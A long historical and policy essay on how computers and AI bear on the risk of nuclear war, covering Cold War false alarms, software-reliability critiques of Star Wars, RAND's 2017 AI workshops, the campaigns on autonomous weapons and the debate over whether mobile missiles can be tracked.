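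Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. A minute before he meant to ring the president, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dated this famous episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, places it on 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right, because the November alarm came in daylight.

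Hart and Goldwater denied that these alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, and Borning agreed. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, assured Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert. But in 1985 GAO's auditors told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Starting a bomber's engines does not commit a country to war, but the other side may notice. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980, but would not rule one out next time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that American officers might have been more nervous if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious quarrel with Moscow. Hart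 and Goldwater also worried that officers might miss a real attack. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers rejected the data, and asked whether the same people would have recognised an attack that began with a few stray errors.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that by 1983 senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty south of Moscow, at the control centre for a new network of warning satellites, when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable.

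Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he had expected a first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and that he had not trusted such a new system. Colleagues watching the satellite's pictures could not make out a rocket plume. The ground radars showed nothing either, but missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above their horizon, so he gave his answer before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. The accepted explanation is that sunlight glinted off high clouds at an angle that caused the satellite and its software to misidentify it as rocket exhaust.

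Much of this account rests on interviews Petrov gave years later, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine. They too could have waited for radar confirmation. His reasoning from the small number of missiles was sensible but not conclusive, because an attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could give orders might have started with only a few.

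The Soviet government kept the incident secret until after the Cold War. Borning, writing in 1987, could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way, so the American critics made their case without the example that is now best known.

Fear of losing its leaders also led Moscow to build Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic retaliatory strike if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost. The National Security Archive notes that a few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. Perimeter might have eased the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning, since retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving, but it also relied heavily on sensors and a few people.

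### Why computer scientists organised

In 1981 employees at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, began discussing nuclear war over the company's email. These discussions grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which became a formal organisation in 1983. Its members believed that people who built large computer systems, unlike the public and its representatives, knew how such systems failed.

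That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million plan for military computing with an emphasis on microelectronics and AI. Its three showpieces were a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system that would follow events, suggest courses of action and send out orders. The AI of the time worked largely from rules that experts had written down. Borning objected that a battle-management program would probably give useful advice only in situations its rule-writers had foreseen. CPSR published a critical assessment of the plan, and DARPA's director replied in print.

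It is less clear how far the plan concerned nuclear war. Borning cites a passage about the need for some vehicles to work in "high-radiation environments", but this is weak evidence because spacecraft are exposed to plenty of radiation in peacetime.

The physicians' congresses also gave CPSR's members, who were mostly American, an audience on both sides of the Cold War. Borning presented an early version of his article to IPPNW's 1984 congress, and Brian Cantwell Smith, one of CPSR's founders, wrote a paper for the next congress, in Budapest (Smith 1985).

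### Specifications, tests and failures that combine

On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. Borning emphasises that the false alarm happened because the people who specified the system's behaviour had not thought of the moon, not because anything had broken.

A specification lists what a program must do in each circumstance. Some computer scientists hoped to prove mathematically that a program met its specification, and by 1985 they could do this for simple compilers and small operating systems. Such a proof only compares two formal descriptions, so it cannot show that the specification covers everything that may happen. For example, the warning system that mistook the moon for a missile attack in 1960 would have passed.

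Ordinary software becomes more reliable with use because programmers fix the unexpected problems that arise. Warning systems get this kind of practice every day in peacetime, but the superpowers could hardly put their forces on high alert together repeatedly to see how their computers behaved. Fixes can also introduce new errors, with a probability of between 20 and 50 per cent according to one textbook that Borning cites.

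Small errors can also coincide. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, and the fighters were escorting Syria's president. The bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report made the others more believable, although they were unrelated.

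The usual defence against a single error is a second sensor, which is how the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were exposed. Its value depends on how independent it is of the first. In an example with invented numbers, a real attack is present in one of every 10 million assessments, and a detector catches practically every attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments. Over 10 billion assessments it will report 1,000 real attacks and about a million false ones, so an alarm is real about 0.1 per cent of the time. A second, independent detector of the same quality will confirm the 1,000 real attacks and, by chance, about 100 of the false ones, so an attack reported by both is real about 91 per cent of the time.

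If the two detectors share software, the same fault can cause a false alarm in both. Suppose the second detector repeats 10 per cent of the first detector's false alarms. About 100,000 false alarms will then pass the check, along with the 1,000 real attacks, so only about 1 per cent of double alarms will be real. An officer looking at the two screens could not tell this case from the previous one.

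| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two independent detectors agree | 1,000 | 100 | about 91% |
| Two detectors with shared software agree | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 1% |

Engineers rarely know in advance how often systems meant to back each other up will fail together. In 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many such safety systems. Redundancy can also introduce new faults. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software, and its launch was delayed by a synchronisation fault that a single computer could not have had. In 1985 GAO listed it as a defect that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Such differences can leave commanders arguing over conflicting information,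 but they also make it less likely that one bug will mislead everyone.

### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was meant to shoot down missiles in several stages of flight. It was to start within about 90 seconds of launch, which left practically no time for a person to make a decision.

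David Parnas, a software engineer on a Pentagon panel advising the programme, resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He was an awkward opponent for the Pentagon because he had worked for years on software for Navy aircraft and told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

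The first essay explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Most traditional engineering deals with continuous quantities, where a small change in input produces a small change in output. An engineer who has tested a beam under two loads can predict a good deal about how it will behave under the loads between them. A program can work perfectly for one number and fail disastrously for the next, because the second number makes it run a sequence of instructions that nobody has tested. Computer hardware is also digital, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Software has far more possible states and little such repetition.

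The second essay is about SDI itself. SDI's programmers would have to write software to recognise warheads and decoys whose behaviour the enemy could change during an attack. The software would run on a network that the enemy was attacking, and its first realistic test would be the war. Parnas recalls debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam, and programmers flying out by helicopter to repair software on Navy ships. Military software became reliable through repairs like these, but a missile war would be over before anyone could make them.

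Parnas had found that systems can keep working when parts fail if the likely failures are known from past experience, failures are rare and independent, there is spare capacity and deadlines can slip. SDI met none of these conditions. He accepted that the software might work, but argued that nobody could be confident of it beforehand, so no president could safely give up nuclear missiles in exchange. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that Parnas repeated this argument to a congressional committee that December. The same month Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, also warned that reliable software for the task might be impossible.

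Not all computer scientists agreed. *Computing for SDI* (JMC, 1985), a note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science prevents anyone from verifying even the most complex program. This is a fair answer to the claim that the software was impossible in principle. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the moon, because a verified program can still fail if its specification is wrong.

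The Pentagon's own Eastport Study Group accepted that software was SDI's most important problem. It proposed a looser design in which battle stations would work largely independently, so that one station's failure would not bring down the rest. Borning, drawing on Parnas, answered that each station would still have to do the whole system's job. He added that the stations would still affect one another, for instance when debris from one station's target confused another's sensors.

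SDI's supporters could also have set a lower goal for it. A defence that stopped half the missiles would not have made them obsolete, but it might have spoiled an enemy's plan for a first strike. The critics' case is much weaker against that goal, because a defence with unreliable software can still complicate an attacker's calculations. A Pentagon study had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million lines of code, and GAO had already counted more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's system. Lines and instructions are different measures, but size alone was probably not the obstacle. NORAD's system was also running five years late, even though its operators could test it against real sensors every day.

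### Launch on warning in court

These doubts mattered most for launch on warning, because a false alarm would start a war. Since the late 1950s, the US Air Force had wanted missiles it could fire within minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In the 1980s officials called launch on warning an option and refused to say when they would use it. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress that the United States was "operationally geared for launch on warning".

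Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist in California, sued the defence secretary over the policy of launching on warning. In one lawsuit, he claimed that the policy unconstitutionally took from Congress its power to declare war. He also claimed that it unlawfully handed the president's decision to subordinates, because the president would not have time to make it. This second claim was based on an engineering fact, the speed at which the system had to work. Federal courts dismissed Johnson's cases without deciding whether the policy was lawful.

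The physicist Richard Garwin offered the most careful defence of a launch capability. He would have activated it only if American submarines became vulnerable. The missiles, about 50 of them, would have been launched unarmed and armed in flight by a coded signal. Garwin calculated that even if stray radio signals reached the missiles a thousand times a minute, the risk of one matching the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

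Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it addressed the wrong danger. People might send the correct code because they believed a false warning, and Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, without confirmation from radar. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming and could not know that they were unarmed. Borning preferred to remove the pressure to respond quickly, and discussed Blair's proposal that the United States withhold any nuclear reply for 24 hours after an attack. Submarines could survive that long, but it was doubtful that the communications carrying their orders could.

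### What the critics changed

The clearest improvements after 1980 owed little to the organised critics. The military and its contractors introduced error checks, a new message format and the rule about comparing sensors before CPSR existed. The computer scientists therefore do not meet the first criterion of the influence test used for the seismologists, because officials had acted before the scientists spoke. The repairs were also incomplete, and GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

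In *Arguments That Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton compares how physicists and computer scientists judged missile defence. Science advisers in the 1950s already knew that a defence would need very fast computers. But they had no accepted way to analyse the risks of software, so they assessed the radars and missiles, which they could analyse with physics. Specialists could speak with authority about a catastrophic software failure only once computing had become a discipline with its own body of knowledge. On Slayton's account, the critics succeeded in bringing a neglected risk into the debate. Engineers still use the critics' argument, and the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* applies it to AI.

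Congress kept funding missile defence research despite the critics' objections. When President George H. W. Bush scaled SDI back to a defence against limited strikes in January 1991, the fading Soviet threat explains the change at least as well as concerns about the software do. That September, Bush took American bombers off alert, so their crews no longer waited beside the runway for a warning. He did the same with 450 older Minuteman II missiles, which the United States was due to eliminate under the START treaty. The newer land-based missiles, Minuteman III and Peacekeeper, remained ready to launch within minutes.

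## AI returns to the disarmament agenda, 2009 to 2022

Arguments about computers and nuclear war faded after 1991, probably because the Soviet Union no longer existed and AI had disappointed its funders. According to Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), early AI researchers won American military money by promising practical uses soon. Neither the rule-based programs of the Cold War nor the early neural networks, which learn from examples, worked well outside the laboratory, and funders repeatedly lost patience. In the late 1980s, for instance, an American project tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to hunt Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time could not do this.

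Concern revived when armed drones spread in the 2000s, and it grew when machine learning began to work.

### Armed drones and the Geneva talks

By 2009 the United States was regularly killing people with remotely piloted aircraft, and engineers were working on machines that could choose targets themselves. That September the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, England. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on governments to discuss arms control for military robots. It proposed bans on armed autonomous machines and on "arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons".

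The proposed nuclear ban would have covered remotely piloted machines as well as autonomous ones. The founders gave no reasons for it. One possible reason is that a drone that has lost radio contact can only follow its program, while a bomber's crew can question an order or turn back. The founders did not mention early-warning computers or software that advises leaders.

In October 2010, a larger workshop in Berlin adopted a longer text by majority vote, and 21 participants signed it. They asked for a ban on putting nuclear weapons on "new kinds" of autonomous or remotely operated systems. The words "new kinds" probably exempted existing ballistic missiles, which already fly without a crew. They also wanted a person to be legally accountable for any decision to start a war. A computer that launched missiles by itself would break that rule. But the signatories allowed exceptions where automation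 had "long been customary", and a government could claim that this covered its warning system.

ICRAC then helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. After the first meeting, in May 2014, Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission. He repeated the points about autonomous weapons and the threshold for war, but not the one about nuclear weapons.

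The Geneva talks were a poor place to raise nuclear command. The convention deals with conventional weapons, and the main legal objection to autonomous weapons is that they might not distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a hydrogen bomb cannot do whether a person or a machine launches it. The Pentagon also defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A program that alerts a president to incoming missiles does not fit that definition, although its mistakes could kill far more people.

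ICRAC had asked for a discussion and got one in under five years, through a campaign it had helped to create. The spread of drones might have prompted governments to talk anyway. They have not agreed on a ban, partly because the convention works by consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, 42 states said in 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations.

### RAND's three workshops

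In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a briefing slide of a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a very large nuclear warhead. Radio hardly works under water, so the drone, then named Status-6, would have to steer itself across an ocean. The drone was close to what ICRAC had wanted to ban six years earlier. Geist and Lohn read it as Russia's answer to American missile defences and to the growing American ability to destroy Russian weapons on the ground.

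Geist and Lohn worked at RAND, a research institute in California that has long advised the US armed forces. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. At the first, 16 people, many of them from RAND, imagined future conflicts and asked which uses of AI would tempt the countries involved. In one of these conflicts, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including prominent AI researchers. At the third, near Washington, 15 people, including officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, considered how to respond to the dangers that the first two groups had identified.

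Participants at the San Francisco workshop split over whether AI could find a rival's hidden missiles. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. A second group, which included an expert on neural networks that generate convincing fakes, disagreed. Researchers had already shown that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program label it as whatever an attacker chooses. A country might therefore be able to prevent the software from recognizing its launchers even when they were visible in the images.

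Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought that tracking missiles or judging escalation was too hard for AI, because data is scarce and decoys are cheap.
- "Alarmists" thought that AI could upset the nuclear balance, and that it would do so even if rivals merely believed it worked.
- "Subversionists" thought that the outcome depended on who could fool the AI. A country that can fool its enemy's tracking software will feel safer, but one that thinks it can fool its enemy's warning system may be tempted to attack.

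The Alarmists' point about belief matters because RAND's calculations suggested that destroying mobile missiles would remain hard. A launcher can drive away while a warhead is in flight. Even an attacker who knew the launcher's exact location when firing would need three of the largest American submarine warheads, with a flight time of ten minutes, to cover the area it could reach. One or two warheads might be enough if they were delivered by nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep these cruise missiles at a distance. Inspectors can check where a missile is based more easily than what a rival's software can do.

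The other danger was AI as an adviser. Geist and Lohn thought that AI might play parts of military war games better than people by 2040, and that commanders would then trust its advice at least as much as a human adviser's. They cited the AI company DeepMind's work on StarCraft, a computer war game, as a step in that direction. DeepMind's program reached grandmaster level in 2019, two years after the workshops. Success in games might lead commanders to trust the software more than they should, since nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange and a real enemy would try to corrupt the training data or the inputs.

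Participants expected the greatest risk just after AI acquired a new ability, before anybody understood its limits. Later, AI might make fewer mistakes than people do. This is an argument for delay and testing rather than a permanent ban. Geist and Lohn also raised the idea of giving a rival a copy of the advisory software, so that the rival could see what would provoke a response. They admitted that the rival might then act just short of provoking one.

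These findings are informed opinion, and Geist and Lohn did not report how many people held each view. They thought the Complacents were probably underrepresented because the participants cared more about AI safety than most engineers do. Participants agreed that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, but not on how. Most doubted that arms control for AI itself was possible or desirable, though a few thought governments might be able to control it through the small number of factories that make advanced chips. Lohn and Geist (2018) presented the results in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, written for readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the American bomb project had founded in 1945.

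### Campaigners and arms controllers take it up

On 27 November 2019 ICAN, the campaign for a nuclear ban, invited about a dozen academics, policymakers and activists to a one-day meeting in Geneva. ICAN reported "near consensus" that cyberattacks and AI would make nuclear use more likely, and little confidence in any easy solution. The group was small and chosen by ICAN, so its agreement doesn't establish what experts in general think. ICAN wanted to know how to explain the danger to the public. The participants also discussed possible benefits, such as using new technology to check disarmament.

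ICAN's briefing *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks* concludes that measures addressing only the additional risk from new technology are inadequate, because the existing risk is already intolerable. It argues that only eliminating nuclear weapons would deal with both risks.

*Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) updated articles that Klare had written between 2018 and 2020 for the magazine of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes negotiated limits on weapons. He drew on official documents and other analysts' research. Klare argues that faster missiles and cyberattacks leave commanders less time, so armed forces automate the sorting of data and the choice of responses on the conventional battlefield. In an American test in September 2020, software interpreted the sensor data, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.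 The Pentagon plans to link this conventional system, known as JADC2, to nuclear command. In his view, a mistake in a conventional battle could then raise the level of nuclear alert, even though only a person could order a launch.

Klare warns that if several countries automate in this way, their systems might react to each other. One side's software could classify a precaution as preparation for an attack and recommend a precaution in response, which the other side's software would misclassify in turn. He calls this a "flash war", a term he borrows from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The term is an analogy with the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs can cause.

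In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a system that would detect an attack and direct the American response using decisions made in advance. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea. Klare is therefore less concerned about a machine with authority to launch than about the gradual automation that generals do support.

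Klare says he wants to balance official enthusiasm for automation by examining its dangers, so he spends little time on what it might improve. He also argues that a machine could not have doubted the false Soviet alarm of 1983 as Stanislav Petrov did. That is too simple, because engineers can build software that reports its own uncertainty. Such an estimate can also be wrong, as the Soviet computer's was.

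### Ten technologies and one label

*Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro 2021), published at King's College London, was a more systematic study of which technologies were most likely, within ten years, to push a crisis between Britain and another nuclear power towards nuclear use. Favaro chose ten technologies after reviewing the literature and interviewing specialists. A panel of 61 experts, 58 per cent from policy and 42 per cent from science and technology, then answered 14 questions about them. Some questions concerned the technologies' effect on a crisis, for instance whether they would help a country disarm its enemy or spread false information. Others covered what might stop Britain from adopting them, such as cost or law. A machine-learning program grouped the technologies with similar scores.

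| Group | Technologies | Effect on a crisis | Ease of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Deepfakes; jamming and faking of satellite signals | Higher | Higher |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles; robot swarms; anti-satellite weapons; AI-powered cyberattacks; close approaches between satellites | Higher | Lower |
| Thwart | Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | Lower | Lower |
| Illuminate | AI for surveillance; small satellites for surveillance | Lower | Higher |

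Favaro concluded that the "distort" group was the most worrying, because a leader who cannot trust the incoming information might strike blindly. More surprisingly, Favaro found that AI for surveillance was an opportunity to make crises more stable, although it had been considered a leading danger in the RAND workshops.

Favaro and RAND reached contradictory findings largely because they asked different questions. Favaro's experts considered how better surveillance would help British decision-makers see more clearly, while RAND asked how a country would react if its rival could see its missiles. Favaro acknowledges that a scoring exercise captures such reactions poorly and rates each technology separately, although the worst effects may come from combinations. There were only ten items to sort, and one cluster contains a single item, so the clusters are little more than a convenient summary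 of the experts' answers.

*Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (Favaro, 2021), her summary for a wider audience, appeared on the website of the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former ministers, officials and generals. In it, Favaro answered critics of the term "emerging technologies", who had pointed out that German engineers designed a hypersonic glider under the Nazis and that weapons have been acting with less human control since the 1970s. She accepted that the term was vague but kept it because policymakers use it, and because it describes a community of experts and their writings better than it describes a fixed set of machines.

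Specialists disagree on which technologies to include. Klare studied four: autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated command. Futter (2021), in *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, chose five, including missile defence, which governments have been developing since the 1950s. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and new technologies* lists six, omitting hypersonic missiles and adding quantum technology. AI and cyberweapons appear in some form on every list. AI is awkward to list as a separate item, though, because it is also a component of several others, such as swarms and deepfakes.

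In June 2020 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, complained that none of the forums on nuclear weapons was discussing how technology affected nuclear risk. The label "emerging technologies" helped get the subject onto diplomats' agendas, because they could raise it without singling out one country's missile or explaining neural networks. But the gain was modest. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, counted 27 references to technology in the 2022 NPT review's draft conclusions, which Russia blocked. Only one of the 27 dealt with the dangers of new technology for nuclear weapons.

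The vagueness also causes problems. Inspectors can count hypersonic missiles but not copies of a program, so the two need different kinds of agreement. The word "emerging" makes old problems look new. Officers were already dealing with misleading computers in 1979, and Futter argues that some of the supposedly new challenges are "more marginal, established and manageable" than people think. Governments can also use a vague threat to justify more weapons. In March 2021 Britain abandoned its plan to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling to 260, citing a "developing range of technological and doctrinal threats".

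### Abolish the weapons or reduce the risk

By 2022 most people working on the subject agreed that AI could make nuclear war more likely. They disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about nuclear weapons. Abolitionists saw AI as another reason to eliminate them, while others wanted to limit the dangerous uses of AI immediately, regardless of progress on disarmament. Both groups used the phrase "risk reduction". Favaro notes that nuclear-armed states use it to mean lowering the chance of nuclear use, while states without the weapons see disarmament as the best way to reduce the risk.

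The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt made the abolitionists' case in *Nuclear deterrence perpetuates nuclear risks* (2020), an article for the European Leadership Network. He argues that the danger comes from possessing nuclear weapons at all, because deterrence relies on machines and people, and both make mistakes. The Cold War false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 support his argument. None of them involved modern AI, so even a perfectly observed ban on AI in nuclear command would still leave the world with the risks of those years. In January 2023, Kmentt told a meeting of European physicians from IPPNW that he could not prove whether deterrence worked, but that "the price of being wrong if it doesn't work is too high", according to CounterPunch's *Nuclear Deterrence and the High Cost of Being Wrong* (2023).

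Abolitionists also worry that safety measures make nuclear weapons seem respectable, because a government that promises to keep AI away from its missiles can present itself as a responsible owner. The Peace and Health Blog's *Nuclear deterrence can never be a responsible or sustainable security strategy* (2025) criticizes governments that have cited arms control as proof of their commitment to the NPT and now propose to rely more on nuclear weapons.

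The best argument for risk-reduction measures is that they don't require anyone to give up a weapon. A government that intends to keep its missiles has good reason to want control over them, so it may accept limits on AI that also suit its rivals. The Arms Control Association held five online workshops on new technologies in 2021 and 2022, each with 12 to 20 former officials and specialists. It then listed steps it considered "likely achievable now or within the next five years", including crisis communications, agreed definitions and declarations that a country can make on its own. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Joint measures were harder to achieve, partly because dialogue among the five NPT nuclear powers had broken down after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, as reported in *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization*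 (Waslekar, Greminger and colleagues, 2022), which also called for humans to stay in the loop.

Risk-reducers can answer Kmentt's argument about the consequences of being wrong by saying that abolition could go wrong too. A country might hide some warheads, or rivals might race to rebuild theirs in a crisis. They can also say that no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty, so the weapons will be around for years. Abolitionists reply that the weapons will remain year after year if nobody presses for their elimination.

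The abolitionists' objection to risk reduction depends on how much, if at all, it delays disarmament. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and abolition is 30 years away. The chance of a war before abolition is then about 26 per cent. If precautions halve the yearly risk, the chance falls to about 14 per cent, a large benefit even to somebody who cares only about abolition. But if the same precautions make governments so comfortable that abolition takes 60 years, the chance rises to about 26 per cent again.

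Both sides can cite historical examples. The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but testing continued. In 1991, by contrast, the United States both took its bombers off alert and agreed to cut its arsenal.

Some measures ought to satisfy both camps. If a country takes its missiles off high alert, its leaders gain time to check a warning, and its armed forces have less reason to automate the response. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first also reduces the role of those weapons. In January 2022 the five NPT nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Waslekar and colleagues point out that the five states committed to neither measure.

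## Can submarines and mobile missiles still hide? The sensor debate, 2007 to 2026

A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack can take them off alert. For missiles on trucks and submarines, survival depends mainly on whether an enemy can find them. A Chinese physicist published detailed calculations on that question in 2007, and specialists at RAND's San Francisco workshop disagreed about it in 2017.

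### How far a truck can drive

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher, which then drives off at 50 km/h, and an attacker's warhead arrives 15 minutes later. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 12.5 kilometres, a circle of about 490 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker needs roughly 17 warheads to be sure of destroying it. If the photograph was an hour and three-quarters old when the attacker fired, the launcher has had two hours to drive. The circle is then about 31,400 square kilometres, and the attacker needs about 1,100 warheads.

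Both areas are upper limits, because a heavy truck has to stay on roads. But circles must overlap to cover the ground completely, so an attacker who had to blanket the whole area would need at least a fifth more warheads. The number needed also depends heavily on the weapon and its flight time, which is why RAND could arrive at a figure of only three warheads per launcher.

The area to be searched grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up takes an hour and three-quarters to circle the Earth and can watch any one place for at most about 13 minutes at a time. The Earth turns underneath it, so its next orbit may miss the place. Analysts call the gap between looks the revisit time, and the usual way to shorten it is to launch more satellites.

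### Li Bin's trucks and the radar satellites

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin (2007) of Tsinghua University in Beijing asked whether 20 DF-31s could survive an American attack. China was then developing the DF-31, a truck-mounted long-range missile. Li worked on the question during a stay at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where Frank von Hippel was among those who commented on the draft.

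Li assumed that China had no early-warning system, that the trucks were already moving in a crisis, and that warheads from American submarines would take 14 minutes to arrive. Each 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a truck within 2.875 kilometres. China had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of land. If the attacker had to cover only the roads, it would need 0.0049 × *v*² warheads per truck, where *v* is the truck's speed in km/h. If the roads were so dense that the attacker had to cover all the ground, it would need about 0.01 × *v*².

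| Truck's speed | Warheads per truck, average roads | Warheads per truck, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Even at 80 warheads per truck, attacking 20 trucks would take 1,600 warheads. The United States had 1,632 of this type on its submarines, plus about 1,400 larger ones on submarines and land-based missiles. Driving away would therefore not save the missiles if the Americans knew where they had started. Li concluded that China had to hide them. It could move them occasionally in peacetime, under cloud, and conceal them somewhere new. The United States would then need to follow each truck all the way from one hiding place to the next.

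The Pentagon hoped to do this with radar satellites. A sharp radar picture normally requires an antenna far too large to launch. Synthetic aperture radar avoids this problem by combining echoes from many points along the satellite's path, as if one enormous antenna had received them all. It works best on stationary objects. To find moving vehicles, the radar uses the Doppler effect. A truck driving towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the echo. Software removes every echo whose frequency has not changed, so only moving objects remain on the screen.

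Li assumed a network of 21 such satellites and looked for ways to escape it. The radar would be unable to detect a truck directly underneath each satellite, where the ground reflects too strongly. Three-storey buildings beside the road would hide a truck until the satellite was 51 degrees above the horizon, leaving the radar less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Trees on both sides would hide it almost completely. A truck driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight produces no Doppler shift, so it would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and could travel up to 560 metres in that time. The radar could pick it up again in open country, but at a busy crossroads an analyst could not tell which of several vehicles was the launcher.

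Software for an earlier version of the system handled crossroads by predicting a separate track along every exit. The number of tracks soon becomes unmanageable, since five crossings with three exits each produce 243 possible routes.

China could also cover the launcher with a box whose flat, slightly tilted sides would deflect most of the radar beam away from the satellite. Li calculated how many satellites the United States would then need to maintain its coverage. The number rose as the truck reflected less of the beam back: 21 satellites for a radar cross-section of 10 square metres, 50 for 2, 200 for 0.2 and 2,139 for 0.01. The last figure is probably too low, because by Li's own geometry the radar's range would be so short that it would reach only ground inside its blind spot.

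A network of 2,000 satellites seemed absurd in 2007. SpaceX now operates several times that many to provide internet access, so the number alone no longer rules out such a network, although a satellite that can pick out moving trucks by radar is harder to build. The other obstacles to tracking mobile missiles depend less on the number of satellites. More satellites would let the radar look between buildings from more angles, but trees would still block the view from most of them. China could also send out decoy trucks, or jam the radar by transmitting on its frequency, though the other side could use the jamming signal to work out roughly where to look.

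The main weakness of Li's analysis is its focus on one kind of sensor. A spy, an intercepted radio message or a photograph taken during maintenance might reveal a hiding place that radar had missed. A fast truck gets further from an incoming warhead but is easier to see on radar that detects motion. Li claimed only that neither country could be confident, not that China's missiles were safe.

The United States cancelled the radar programme in 2008. Congress had already ended the programme's predecessor in 2000 over doubts about cost and schedule, so Li's arguments are not needed to explain the 2008 cancellation.

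### A new era of counterforce

The American political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology had made nuclear weapons much harder to hide and was also undermining hardening, the other usual way to protect them.

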